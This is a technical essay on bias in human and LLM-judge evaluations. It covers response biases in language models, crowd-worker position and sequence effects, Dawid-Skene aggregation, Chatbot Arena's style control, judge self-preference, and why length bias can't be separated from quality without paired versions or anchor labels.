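The gap on each item is the true difference plus the item's bias. If we add any amount to the true difference and subtract the same amount from every item's bias, the gaps stay the same. A bias that all items share therefore can't be distinguished from a real difference, however many people answer. To separate the two, the developer needs outside information, such as an item known to be unbiased or a record of behavior. Evaluators have the same problem when all their LLM judges share a bias.

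Reversed items can supply some of the missing information. If group B merely agrees more, it will score higher on ordinary items and lower on reversed ones after their scores are flipped. If its members flatter themselves more, they will score higher on both, and the developer still can't tell self-flattery from a real difference.

### Response biases in language models

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether language models react to survey wording as people do. They gave 2,578 pairs of original and modified questions to nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families. Some changes, such as turning a neutral question into one that invites agreement, were known to affect people's answers, while others, such as typing errors, were known not to.

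No model matched the human pattern on all five biases, and every model reacted significantly to some changes that people ignore. Models trained on human feedback reacted less to the changes that sway people and more to the typing errors.

Braun tested five later models, including GPT-4o, on almost 38,000 question variations about legal texts. In English, all five answered "no" to a yes/no question more often than they chose the second option of a neutral question such as "valid or void?". Most also did so when the yes/no question was "Do you disagree...?". Braun concludes that the models lean toward "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

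That comparison is misleading for the "disagree" questions, because "no" there corresponds to the first option. The "agree" and "disagree" questions work better as a balanced pair. A model that interprets both correctly and has no preference for either word should answer "yes" half the time. In Braun's English data, GPT-4o answered "yes" 49% of the time and the four open models 60% to 65%. The open models' rates look more like human acquiescence than its opposite.

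Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" to 67% of the "agree" questions and 59% of the "disagree" questions. Part of this could be explained by the model often misreading "disagree" as "agree". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some current models lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no".

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire, in which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait were reversed, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. They averaged each respondent's answers to ordinary and reversed items separately, without reverse-scoring the reversed ones. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high average on ordinary items should have a low average on reversed items. If they differ mainly in how much they favor one end of the scale, those with a high average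 on ordinary items should also have a high average on reversed items.

The correlation between the two averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people, depending on the trait, and from +0.61 to +0.81 for the models. A preference for one end of the scale accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Five of the models, all open, gave the same number for every item.

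The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias was about the same as a person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice as large for openness and extraversion.

On a questionnaire without reversed items, a model that always favors high numbers would seem to have a strong and stable personality. After balancing, the models in this study mostly scored near the midpoint on every trait, so most of the apparent personality differences between them disappeared.

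## Crowdsourced labels and preference votes

An evaluator can show an LLM judge the same two answers in both orders because the judge keeps no memory of the first call. A crowd worker may remember the first showing, and a second judgment costs as much as the first. Many projects therefore show each worker a pair only once and randomize which answer goes on which side.

When each worker sees the two answers in random order, side bias averages out over many votes but stays in each single vote, as it does with an LLM judge. With only five workers, independent coin tosses put the same answer on the left at least four times in 37.5% of cases. For small panels, it's better to split the two orders as evenly as possible, for instance three and three with six workers. Even then, the bias cancels only on average, because different people see each order and one group may prefer the left more strongly.

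Crowd workers differ in position bias. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) flags 6 of 346 workers as position-biased in a task about which of two texts is harder to read. One chose the left text 19 times out of 22, and another chose the right text 19 times out of 23. A third worker chose the left text all five times, which is weak evidence of bias because some of the 346 workers could do so by chance. In a set of image comparisons, one worker chose the left side all 90 times.

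If responses aren't randomly assigned to sides, side bias is hard to distinguish from a difference in quality. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), workers preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. The workers may have favored the answer they read last, or stronger models may have written Response 2 more often. The workers' helpfulness ratings show a similar gap, 39.3% against 33.9%. That fits the second explanation, but the workers saw both responses when they rated them, so order could have affected the ratings too.

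The researchers also trained one type of reward model on each pair in both orders, flipping the label when they swapped the order. This keeps the model from learning to prefer whichever response comes second. But if a worker chose a response because of its position, both copies still label that response as better, so the error stays in the data.

### When one item shifts the next rating

The order of tasks matters as well as the order of answers. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, analyzed ratings of machine translations. At least 15 workers rated each batch of 100 items on a slider, and all of them saw the items in the same random order.

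When one worker scored each translation, translations shown after a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those shown after a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers still left a gap of 0.12, because all 15 had just seen the same preceding translation.

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker the items in a separate random order. The effect of the previous item then differs between workers, and averaging 15 workers' ratings reduces the typical error from this effect to about a quarter of its size in a single rating. The carryover designs used in questionnaires would balance the effects more exactly, but random orders are easier to arrange for a large crowd.

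Workers can also become less likely to repeat an answer they have just given. When they had to decide which of two events happened first, giving one answer lowered the reasonably accurate workers' odds of giving it again on the next item by about 43%. Mathur and colleagues suggest that these workers may have been contrasting each item with the previous one or following the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical outcomes is due to end.

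Showing all annotators the translations in the same order does little harm when comparing translation systems, because each system's translations follow good and bad ones about equally often. But the scores of individual translations stay biased, which matters to anyone who trains an automatic metric on them.

When annotators see texts in different orders, sequence effects can look like disagreement between people. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who felt that they gave texts lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective ones. Each annotator had a different random order, so such shifts may explain part of the disagreement in the scores.

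### The Dawid–Skene model

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a model that estimates each worker's biases from the labels, instead of arranging the tasks so that the biases cancel.

The model assumes that every item *i* has a hidden true label $T_i$, and that a share $p_t$ of all items has the true label *t*. Each worker *k* has a confusion matrix, whose entry $\pi^{(k)}_{t,l}$ is the probability that the worker answers *l* when the true label is *t*. The model also assumes that workers err independently given the true label.

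Neither the true labels nor the matrices are known, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Start with a guess at each item's true label, such as the share of workers who chose each label.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each worker's matrix and the shares $p_t$ by counting. An item that is 70% likely to be offensive counts as 0.7 of an offensive item.
3. Use the matrices to update the probability of each true label, with $l_{ik}$ as the label that worker *k* gave item *i*:

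$$P(T_i = t \mid \text{labels}) \propto p_t \prod_k \pi^{(k)}_{t,\,l_{ik}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that workers flag offensive comments, that 20% of comments are offensive, and that the algorithm has found two kinds of worker:

| Worker | Flags offensive comments | Flags acceptable comments |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 40% |
| Lenient | 70% | 5% |

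A majority vote can label a comment offensive when it probably isn't, as when two strict workers flag it and a lenient one doesn't. Each strict worker's flag multiplies the odds that the comment is offensive by only 0.95/0.40, or 2.4, while the lenient worker's not flagging it multiplies them by 0.30/0.95, or 0.32. If the odds start at 0.25, they end at 0.45, which is a 31% chance.

Symmetrizing the question, by asking half the time whether the comment is acceptable, would cancel a worker's habit of answering "yes" but not their strictness. The Dawid–Skene model can estimate both habits without a second version of the task. If the labels are "left is better" and "right is better", it can also estimate side bias. A worker who always answers "left" does so equally often whichever side is better, so their votes don't affect the estimated labels.

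Estimating a matrix for each worker takes a lot of data. With four classes, each matrix has 12 free entries, and 20 labels from one worker aren't enough to estimate them well. The matrix is also an average over items, so it doesn't capture a bias that appears only on some kinds of comment.

Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, apply a similar idea to rankings. In their model, a worker's choices sometimes follow Bradley–Terry and sometimes depend on irrelevant features, such as which side an item is on. They estimate from the data how often each worker does each. They tested the model on 13,856 comparisons of how hard texts are to read, adding simulated workers who always chose the first text. Of the methods compared, only theirs stayed stable in accuracy as the number of simulated workers grew to match the number of real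 ones.

However, the evaluator has to list the irrelevant features in advance, and mixtures of biases are harder to handle. When half of the simulated workers in a search engine comparison favored the left side and half favored Yandex, a simpler model with one reliability score per worker looked more stable.

### When workers share an error

The Dawid–Skene model is not given the correct labels, so it estimates each worker's reliability from the workers' agreement with one another. Suppose 60 of 100 comments are acceptable and 40 are offensive, including 10 sarcastic insults. Three workers take the sarcasm literally and label those 10 acceptable, but label everything else correctly. Because they agree on all 100 comments, the algorithm, which starts from their votes, estimates that none of them ever errs and stops with 10 wrong labels.

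If we add a fourth worker who labels all 100 comments correctly, the algorithm estimates that this worker wrongly flags 10 of 70 acceptable comments, an error rate of 14%, and that the other three make no errors.

The assumption of independent errors causes this. If each of the three workers independently missed a quarter of the offensive comments, all three would miss the same comment only 1 time in 64. Ten joint misses among 40 comments would be extremely unlikely, so the model fits the data better by treating those comments as acceptable. Adding more workers who misread sarcasm would make the wrong result look more certain. LLM judges with correlated errors cause the same problem.

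The data also don't determine which hidden class is which. If we rename every "offensive" comment "acceptable" and vice versa, and swap the rows of each worker's matrix, the probability of the observed labels stays exactly the same. In this swapped solution, the workers are nearly always wrong. Starting from the majority vote usually avoids this solution, which amounts to assuming that most workers are right more often than not.

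Anchor labels, a small set of trusted verdicts, can establish which label each inferred class should get. They can also expose an error that the workers share, but only if they include the kind of item on which the workers fail. For example, trusted labels for 20 plainly worded comments would not show whether workers misread sarcasm.

### Chatbot Arena

Votes on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, express preferences, and there is often no true label to recover. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear only after the vote, and votes cast with the names visible don't count toward the ranking. The models are paired in random battles, so over many votes, a general preference for the left side shouldn't favor any particular model.

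Answers can contain clues to who wrote them even when the names are hidden. In the search engine data that Bugakova and colleagues used, some workers could guess the hidden engine from its fonts and background. Regular users of a chatbot may similarly recognize its style. Some users ask the models who they are. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter that removes such conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes.

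Even with randomized sides, some biases need to be corrected in the statistical model. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. It found that these votes favored the model on the left and models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry regression, but it did not report how large the biases were. Randomizing sides does not address the company bias. It does keep the left-side bias from favoring a particular model, though that bias would still shrink the measured differences between models. Ties can hide position bias, and these votes exclude them, which may be partly why the left-side bias became visible.

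Earlier answers also matter in Arena's regular battles, where the winning answer becomes part of the conversation for the next two models if the user continues after voting. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, found that Gemini models won less often in later votes of a session, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline from the first vote to the second was much smaller when the previous answer came from another Gemini model. A model may write better continuations of text that resembles its own, so this effect, unlike the sequence effects in translation ratings, need not come from the voters.

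### Style control

Voters still see how long an answer is and how it is formatted. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added these features to the regression:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{left wins}) = q_{\text{left}} - q_{\text{right}} + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s$$

Each $z_s$ is the normalized difference between the two answers in one feature: length in tokens, or the number of headers, bold passages or lists. The coefficient $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly that feature affects votes. For length, $z_s$ is based on the difference divided by the sum of the two lengths. A 20-token difference therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

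Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes twice as much, and the length coefficient is 0.9. The longer answers gain 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.3 logits and win 57% of the votes. Ordinary Bradley–Terry would count this advantage as higher quality. With style control, the length term accounts for the advantage, and the two models get the same score.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas Arena's regression fits one coefficient for all models. Arena's regression can therefore use votes on other models to estimate the effect of length even for a model whose answers are always long, but it assumes that extra length helps every model equally.

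After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with the then-current ChatGPT model, and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third. Length had by far the largest effect of the style features.

These shifts show how much the scores depend on style, but not that the new ranking is more accurate. Li and colleagues call their analysis observational. As with length-controlled AlpacaEval, the regression can attribute some of the effect of better content, such as an explanation of the reasoning, to length.

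Style control has since become part of Arena's standard method. In August 2025, Arena returned its search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley–Terry because style affected search votes differently from chat votes. This implies that style control was already the default elsewhere, and Arena's FAQ still mentions it in 2026. *Arena's Sentiment Control* extends the method to the emotional tone of answers, with the same warning about unmeasured causes. Style's effect on votes hasn't obviously weakened, as LMArena found fairly stable style coefficients in its 2025 data.

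### Is style a bias?

One side of the dispute argues that good presentation can hide errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes, a preference few people would defend if they knew about the errors.

The other side holds that people are entitled to like clear, friendly or detailed answers. LMArena has said it is good when its data help developers optimize models for the preferences of millions of people. In April 2025, after Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, LMArena objected to Meta's disclosure, not to the customization itself. Its statement, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. LMArena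 also added the public version of the model to the site.

A voter who picks an answer because its headings helped them find the right step has a good reason, but one who picks a wrong answer because its headings make it look thorough has made a mistake. The two votes look identical in the data, and style control discounts both. The ordinary ranking is therefore the better guide to which model people will enjoy using. The style-controlled ranking probably reflects the models' knowledge and abilities more closely, though it may underrate a model whose long answers deserve their votes.

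Li and colleagues planned randomized trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. Showing voters the same content with and without headings would show how much the headings alone change votes, but not whether they help the reader. To learn that, an evaluator has to check what happens after reading, such as whether people can answer a question correctly. Arena's leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June 2026, does some of this by counting what users do, such as downloading a file the agent made or asking it to try again.

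## Biases that symmetrization leaves in place

An order swap cancels position bias but keeps the antisymmetric part of the verdicts, which contains the difference in quality and every bias that follows an answer when it changes position. Some errors also survive because the judge repeats them however the answers are presented, because nobody thought to test for their cause, or because the transformation itself changed which verdict is correct.

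### What survives

Many biases come from an answer's own text, such as its length, formatting or tone. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges for 12 biases. To test for bias toward a confident tone, they had a language model rewrite pairs of answers so that the better one sounded hesitant and the worse one certain, as in "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9". This overturned 5.9% of the correct verdicts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.4% of those by Prometheus 7B, a small model trained for judging.

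Across all 12 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so some of the changes were probably ordinary instability rather than bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts changed from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, which is much harder to explain as instability.

A judge can also lack the knowledge to spot a mistake. If it accepts that the square root of 36 is 7 "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36", it will probably do so in either answer order and under any label. Zhou and colleagues call this a judgment error rather than a bias, because no irrelevant feature caused it. Correcting for style will not help, so the evaluator needs a more capable judge or a reference answer.

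Evaluators can only correct for features they have thought of. An evaluator who suspects length bias, for example, might correct for word count. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini always preferred answers with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content, but that judges penalized answers padded with obvious filler. Both additions make an answer longer, so the word-count correction would treat them alike.

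Zhou and colleagues put the better answer first and inserted a phrase beginning "wait, wait, wait" between the two answers, as if the second corrected the first. Depending on the judge, this overturned 7% to 34% of correct verdicts. Swapping the answers would cancel this effect, because the phrase favors whichever answer comes second, but it might not if the phrase were part of one of the answers.

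Finally, a transformation can change which answer is better. Zhou and colleagues started with 500 answer pairs for each bias. For nine of the biases, they edited the answers and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether the same answer was still better. Only 291 to 397 pairs per bias passed.

The check probably overstates the damage. Adding a sentence such as "I am a woman" to one answer can hardly make it worse, yet 173 of the 500 pairs with such additions failed the check. Gemini may have disagreed with the original human labels, or it may have reacted to the added sentence.

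### A judge's preference for its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers. It is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its answers simply because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of the preference was justified. Harmful self-preference, where a judge favors its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge had failed.

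One way around the problem is to compare how different judges treat the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, with the model names hidden and the order randomized. The table shows the average rank that each model's answers received from the other seven judges and from the model itself, where 1 is best. The ranks are calculated from the study's published win rates and differences.

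| Model | Rank from other judges | Rank from itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average, and correcting for position did not change this figure. About an eighth of the gap arises because the other judges also move their own answers up, which pushes everyone else's down. Claude Opus 5's seemingly moderate gap could hardly have been larger, because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average.

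Neither the scoring criteria nor the authors' names explain the effect. Without a rubric, the average difference was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Naming the author of every answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on another sample of 200. The judges were therefore probably reacting to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it used. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so we can't yet say whether a judge or its rivals ranked the judge's answers more accurately.

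Excluding each model from judging its own answers may not be enough. Judges ranked the two answers from their own company's models, one of which was their own, 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. If both this figure and the 1.22 are simple averages, judges favored answers from their company's other model by about 1.2 places, nearly as much as their own. An evaluator should therefore also exclude judges made by the same company as the model being judged.

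Scores and ranks can also give opposite impressions of the same judge. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, but still ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. It apparently grades all answers strictly, and other models' answers more strictly than its own.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies greatly exaggerated self-preference. A judge that failed a question may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't identify the right one. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeated the comparison. On the MMLU exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65% chance of being better than a correct one. It gave other models' wrong answers a 42% chance, so only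 the 23-point difference is evidence of self-preference.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* had reported that written reasoning reduces harmful self-preference, but with the control, Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results, and some Qwen models favored themselves more when they reasoned first.

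These experiments used older models, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4, and a judge's uncertainty can't explain all of the newer medical results. A judge that can't distinguish good answers from bad ones tends to rank them all near the middle. This could partly explain why the two Qwen models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, since those judges placed them near the bottom. It can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers almost at the top when the other judges placed them near the middle.

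Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that some judges favored their own answers and others disfavored them. They used pairs of answers that two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored as nearly equal. They scored each judge by how often it picked its own answer in both orders, minus how often it picked a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. Eight of 20 models had clearly positive scores, nine had negative scores and three were near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat, an open model from Meituan, chose its own answers in 74% of cases against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19% of cases against a baseline of 42%.

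A negative score can mean that a judge is biased against its own answers, but it can also arise if swapping the order changes the judge's verdict more often when one of the answers is its own. The pairs were also equal only according to two particular models. The positive scores are more informative because they show self-preference that an order swap failed to remove.

### Why comparisons can't separate quality from length

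An evaluator might hope to estimate such biases from the verdicts and subtract them, as with position bias. Xu and colleagues prove that this is impossible if each answer has its own unknown quality. Their model extends Bradley–Terry. If answer *a* comes first,

$$\operatorname{logit} P(a \text{ beats } b) = q_a - q_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \beta$$

Here $q$ is quality, $x$ is a feature such as length, $c$ is the judge's bias toward that feature, and $\beta$ is the bonus for appearing first.

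Now choose any number $\delta$. Add $\delta x_i$ to the quality of every answer $i$, and subtract $\delta$ from the length coefficient $c$. The logit becomes

$$(q_a + \delta x_a) - (q_b + \delta x_b) + (c - \delta)(x_a - x_b) + \beta$$

The $\delta$ terms cancel, leaving the original logit. Every comparison therefore has the same probability as before, even though the qualities and the bias are different.

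Suppose *a* has 300 words and *b* has 100, with $x$ in hundreds of words, and the judge favors *a* by 0.6 logits after the position effect is gone. Here are three of the infinitely many explanations:

| Length bias $c$ | Quality of *a* | Quality of *b* | Difference in quality | Effect of length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
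| 1 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −1.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

In the first row *a* is better, and in the other two *b* is better. Comparing the two answers with others doesn't help, because the same change works for the whole collection at once. The data determine only each answer's apparent quality, $q + cx$, up to a constant that is the same for all answers. A bias shared by every item in a questionnaire causes the same difficulty, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is familiar from psychometrics.

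Order bias doesn't have this problem because the same answer can come first in one comparison and second in the next while its quality stays the same. No adjustment to the answers' qualities can therefore have the same effect as a bonus for coming first.

More comparisons don't help either. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from four judges. They fixed the length bias at different values and refitted the model's other parameters each time. The model fit the verdicts equally well at every value. The largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest but contained no more information about length bias.

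A computer will still return an estimate if the model includes a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. The usual prior treats quality as unrelated to length. With $\phi = q + cx$ for apparent quality, the estimate is then approximately

$$\hat c \approx \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\phi, x)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}$$

This is the slope of a straight line fitted to apparent quality against length. The method attributes the whole slope to bias, including any part due to longer answers really being better. The length regressions in AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena avoid the exact tie by estimating one strength per model instead of one per answer, but make a similar assumption about each model's longer and shorter answers.

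### When a correction helps

The assumption sometimes holds, and the correction can then work very well. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 short answers about the Moon, each with six statements drawn from a list of true and false ones. Quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to about half of the answers, which they chose so that the added clauses had almost no correlation with quality. Fifteen judges compared the answers in both orders. The table shows recall, the share of the five best answers that the resulting ranking put in its top five.

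| Judge | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Seven stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.12 | 0.08 |

For the first five judges, taking a majority vote over both orders left average recall unchanged at 0.61. The correction for elaboration raised it to 0.85. A simpler method that fits a line to the scores and subtracts it did equally well, which is unsurprising given the formula above. The gains were statistically significant for Llama and Qwen, the two judges with ten sets of answers each. The other three had too few sets for the researchers' test.

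The correction couldn't help the stronger judges because they already found all five of the best answers. Any style bias they have was too weak to outweigh false statements about the Moon, but it could still decide a comparison between two equally accurate answers. The researchers also had only one to three sets of answers for each of these judges. Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred the plainer answers, did worse with the correction.

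Length correction does harm when longer answers are often better. Suppose, as a simplification, that a one-standard-deviation increase in length sways the judge as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in quality. If quality and length have correlation $r$, the uncorrected scores correlate with true quality at $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$. Subtracting the whole slope of score on length leaves only the part of quality uncorrelated with length, which correlates with true quality at $\sqrt{1-r^2}$.

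| Correlation of quality with length | Accuracy of uncorrected scores | Accuracy of corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The two are equal at a correlation of 0.5, and above that the correction does more harm than good. A stronger bias leaves more error to remove, so the correction stays useful at higher correlations. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated the search for the best answers. The correction began to do harm at a correlation of 0.22 when the bias was weak and 0.60 when it was strong. The number of answers also mattered, but the settings of the prior mattered little. An evaluator can't use these numbers as a general threshold, and calculating the correlation for a new task requires knowing the answers' true qualities.

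Results on existing benchmarks were also mixed. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to be better, and correcting for length lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, recall fell from 0.58 to 0.52, although GPT-4's rankings may themselves favor longer answers. On one adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer often looks more impressive, correcting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. But the researchers fitted that correction to human labels, so the result doesn't show that an evaluator could have found the correction from the judge's verdicts alone.

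### Testing a correction with anchor labels

An evaluator can decide whether to use a correction by checking it against anchor labels. Xu and colleagues compare how well the corrected and uncorrected rankings agree with these labels, and apply the correction only if it passes this check. The check can show whether removing the slope makes the ranking better or worse, but it doesn't measure the bias itself.

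The rule was tested on 60 sets of answers, with the anchor labels drawn 100 times for each. With five labels, it switched on a harmful correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions. With ten or more labels, it never did so, but 60 sets are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 6%.

The rule's main weakness is that it often rejects corrections that would help. It switched on a useful correction in only 22% of decisions with five labels and 59% with 40. With 40 labels, average recall on those sets was 0.76, compared with 0.85 with the correction always on. The 40 labels cost about $0.14 when a strong model supplied them, ten times as much as having the cheap judge compare the answers. The evaluator can reuse the decision on similar tasks if the relation between length and quality stays about the same.

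The source of the anchor labels matters more than their price. If the model that supplies them shares the cheap judge's bias toward elaborate answers, the rule will tend to reject a correction that people would want. At least some anchor labels should come from people who can check the answers, or from tasks with known solutions.

### Showing the same content in two versions

The proof above depends on each answer having its own quality and only one length. An evaluator can remove that condition with paired rendering, which presents the same content in two versions that differ only in the suspected feature. Both versions share one quality parameter, which cancels when the judge compares them.

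Suppose a judge compares a plain and an elaborate version of one answer. With the elaborate version first, its logit for the first answer is 1.5. With the plain version first, it is −0.7. The position effect is the same in both cases, while the effect of elaboration changes sign, so

$$c + \beta = 1.5, \qquad -c + \beta = -0.7$$

The solution is $c = 1.1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. This is the same split as in an ordinary order swap. The antisymmetric part usually mixes quality with style, but here the two versions are equally good, so all of it is style bias. The evaluator can subtract 1.1 from the apparent quality of every elaborate answer.

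Xu and colleagues tested the method with four open judges. They analyzed the same verdicts twice, first giving each version its own quality and then giving both versions a shared one. They measured the evidence about elaboration bias by how much better the best estimate explains the verdicts than the worst value within 1 logit of it, expressed in nats (natural-log units). The first analysis gave 0 nats at every sample size. The second gave 10.8 nats with eight pairs of versions, which means the best estimate explains the verdicts about 50,000 times better, and 172.7 nats with 40 pairs.

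The method assumes that the two versions are equally good. That assumption is easy to defend for lists of true and false statements with empty clauses added, but harder to defend for an explanation that headings might make clearer. The evaluator also has to assume that the bias is as strong when the judge compares different answers as when it compares two versions of the same one. The test doesn't measure bias from features that the evaluator didn't vary.

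### Style bias and the nine-strategy comparison

*A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, Sadman Kabir Soumik's comparison of nine strategies and five judges, applied this idea to formatting. For 50 questions, the judges compared a markdown version, with headings and lists, with a plain prose version of the same content, and saw each pair in both orders. Style bias is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. The last column shows how often each judge chose markdown on 30 of the pairs.

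| Judge | Style bias, all topics | Mathematics | Creative writing | Chose markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |

Position bias in this study was at most 0.04, perhaps partly because the judges could declare ties. They could also declare ties between markdown and prose, but four of the five seldom did.

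Two human annotators who judged the same 30 pairs chose markdown 57% of the time. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so the choice seems to have been close to arbitrary for them. One annotator was Soumik, and two people are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap between their 57% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is too large for the small sample to explain. How much of the preference is unjustified in mathematics is less clear, since structure may help readers most there and the human results aren't broken down by topic.

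The strategies included order swaps, a rubric with five criteria, step-by-step reasoning, and panels of several judgments. Combining a swap with the rubric and reasoning helped most on MT-Bench. The next table compares this combination with a simple prompt that uses one order. The last two columns show the judges' preference for answers that were about 2.8 times as long but contained no new facts. Negative values mean the judges preferred the shorter version.

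| Judge | MT-Bench, simple | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, simple | LLMBar, combined | Length bias, simple | Length bias, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% | −0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | −0.04 | 0.28 |
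| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The strategy raised agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench by 4.5 to 11.5 points for three judges and hardly changed it for the other two. On LLMBar's adversarial cases, it lowered agreement for three judges, partly because of the tie rule, as with swapping alone.

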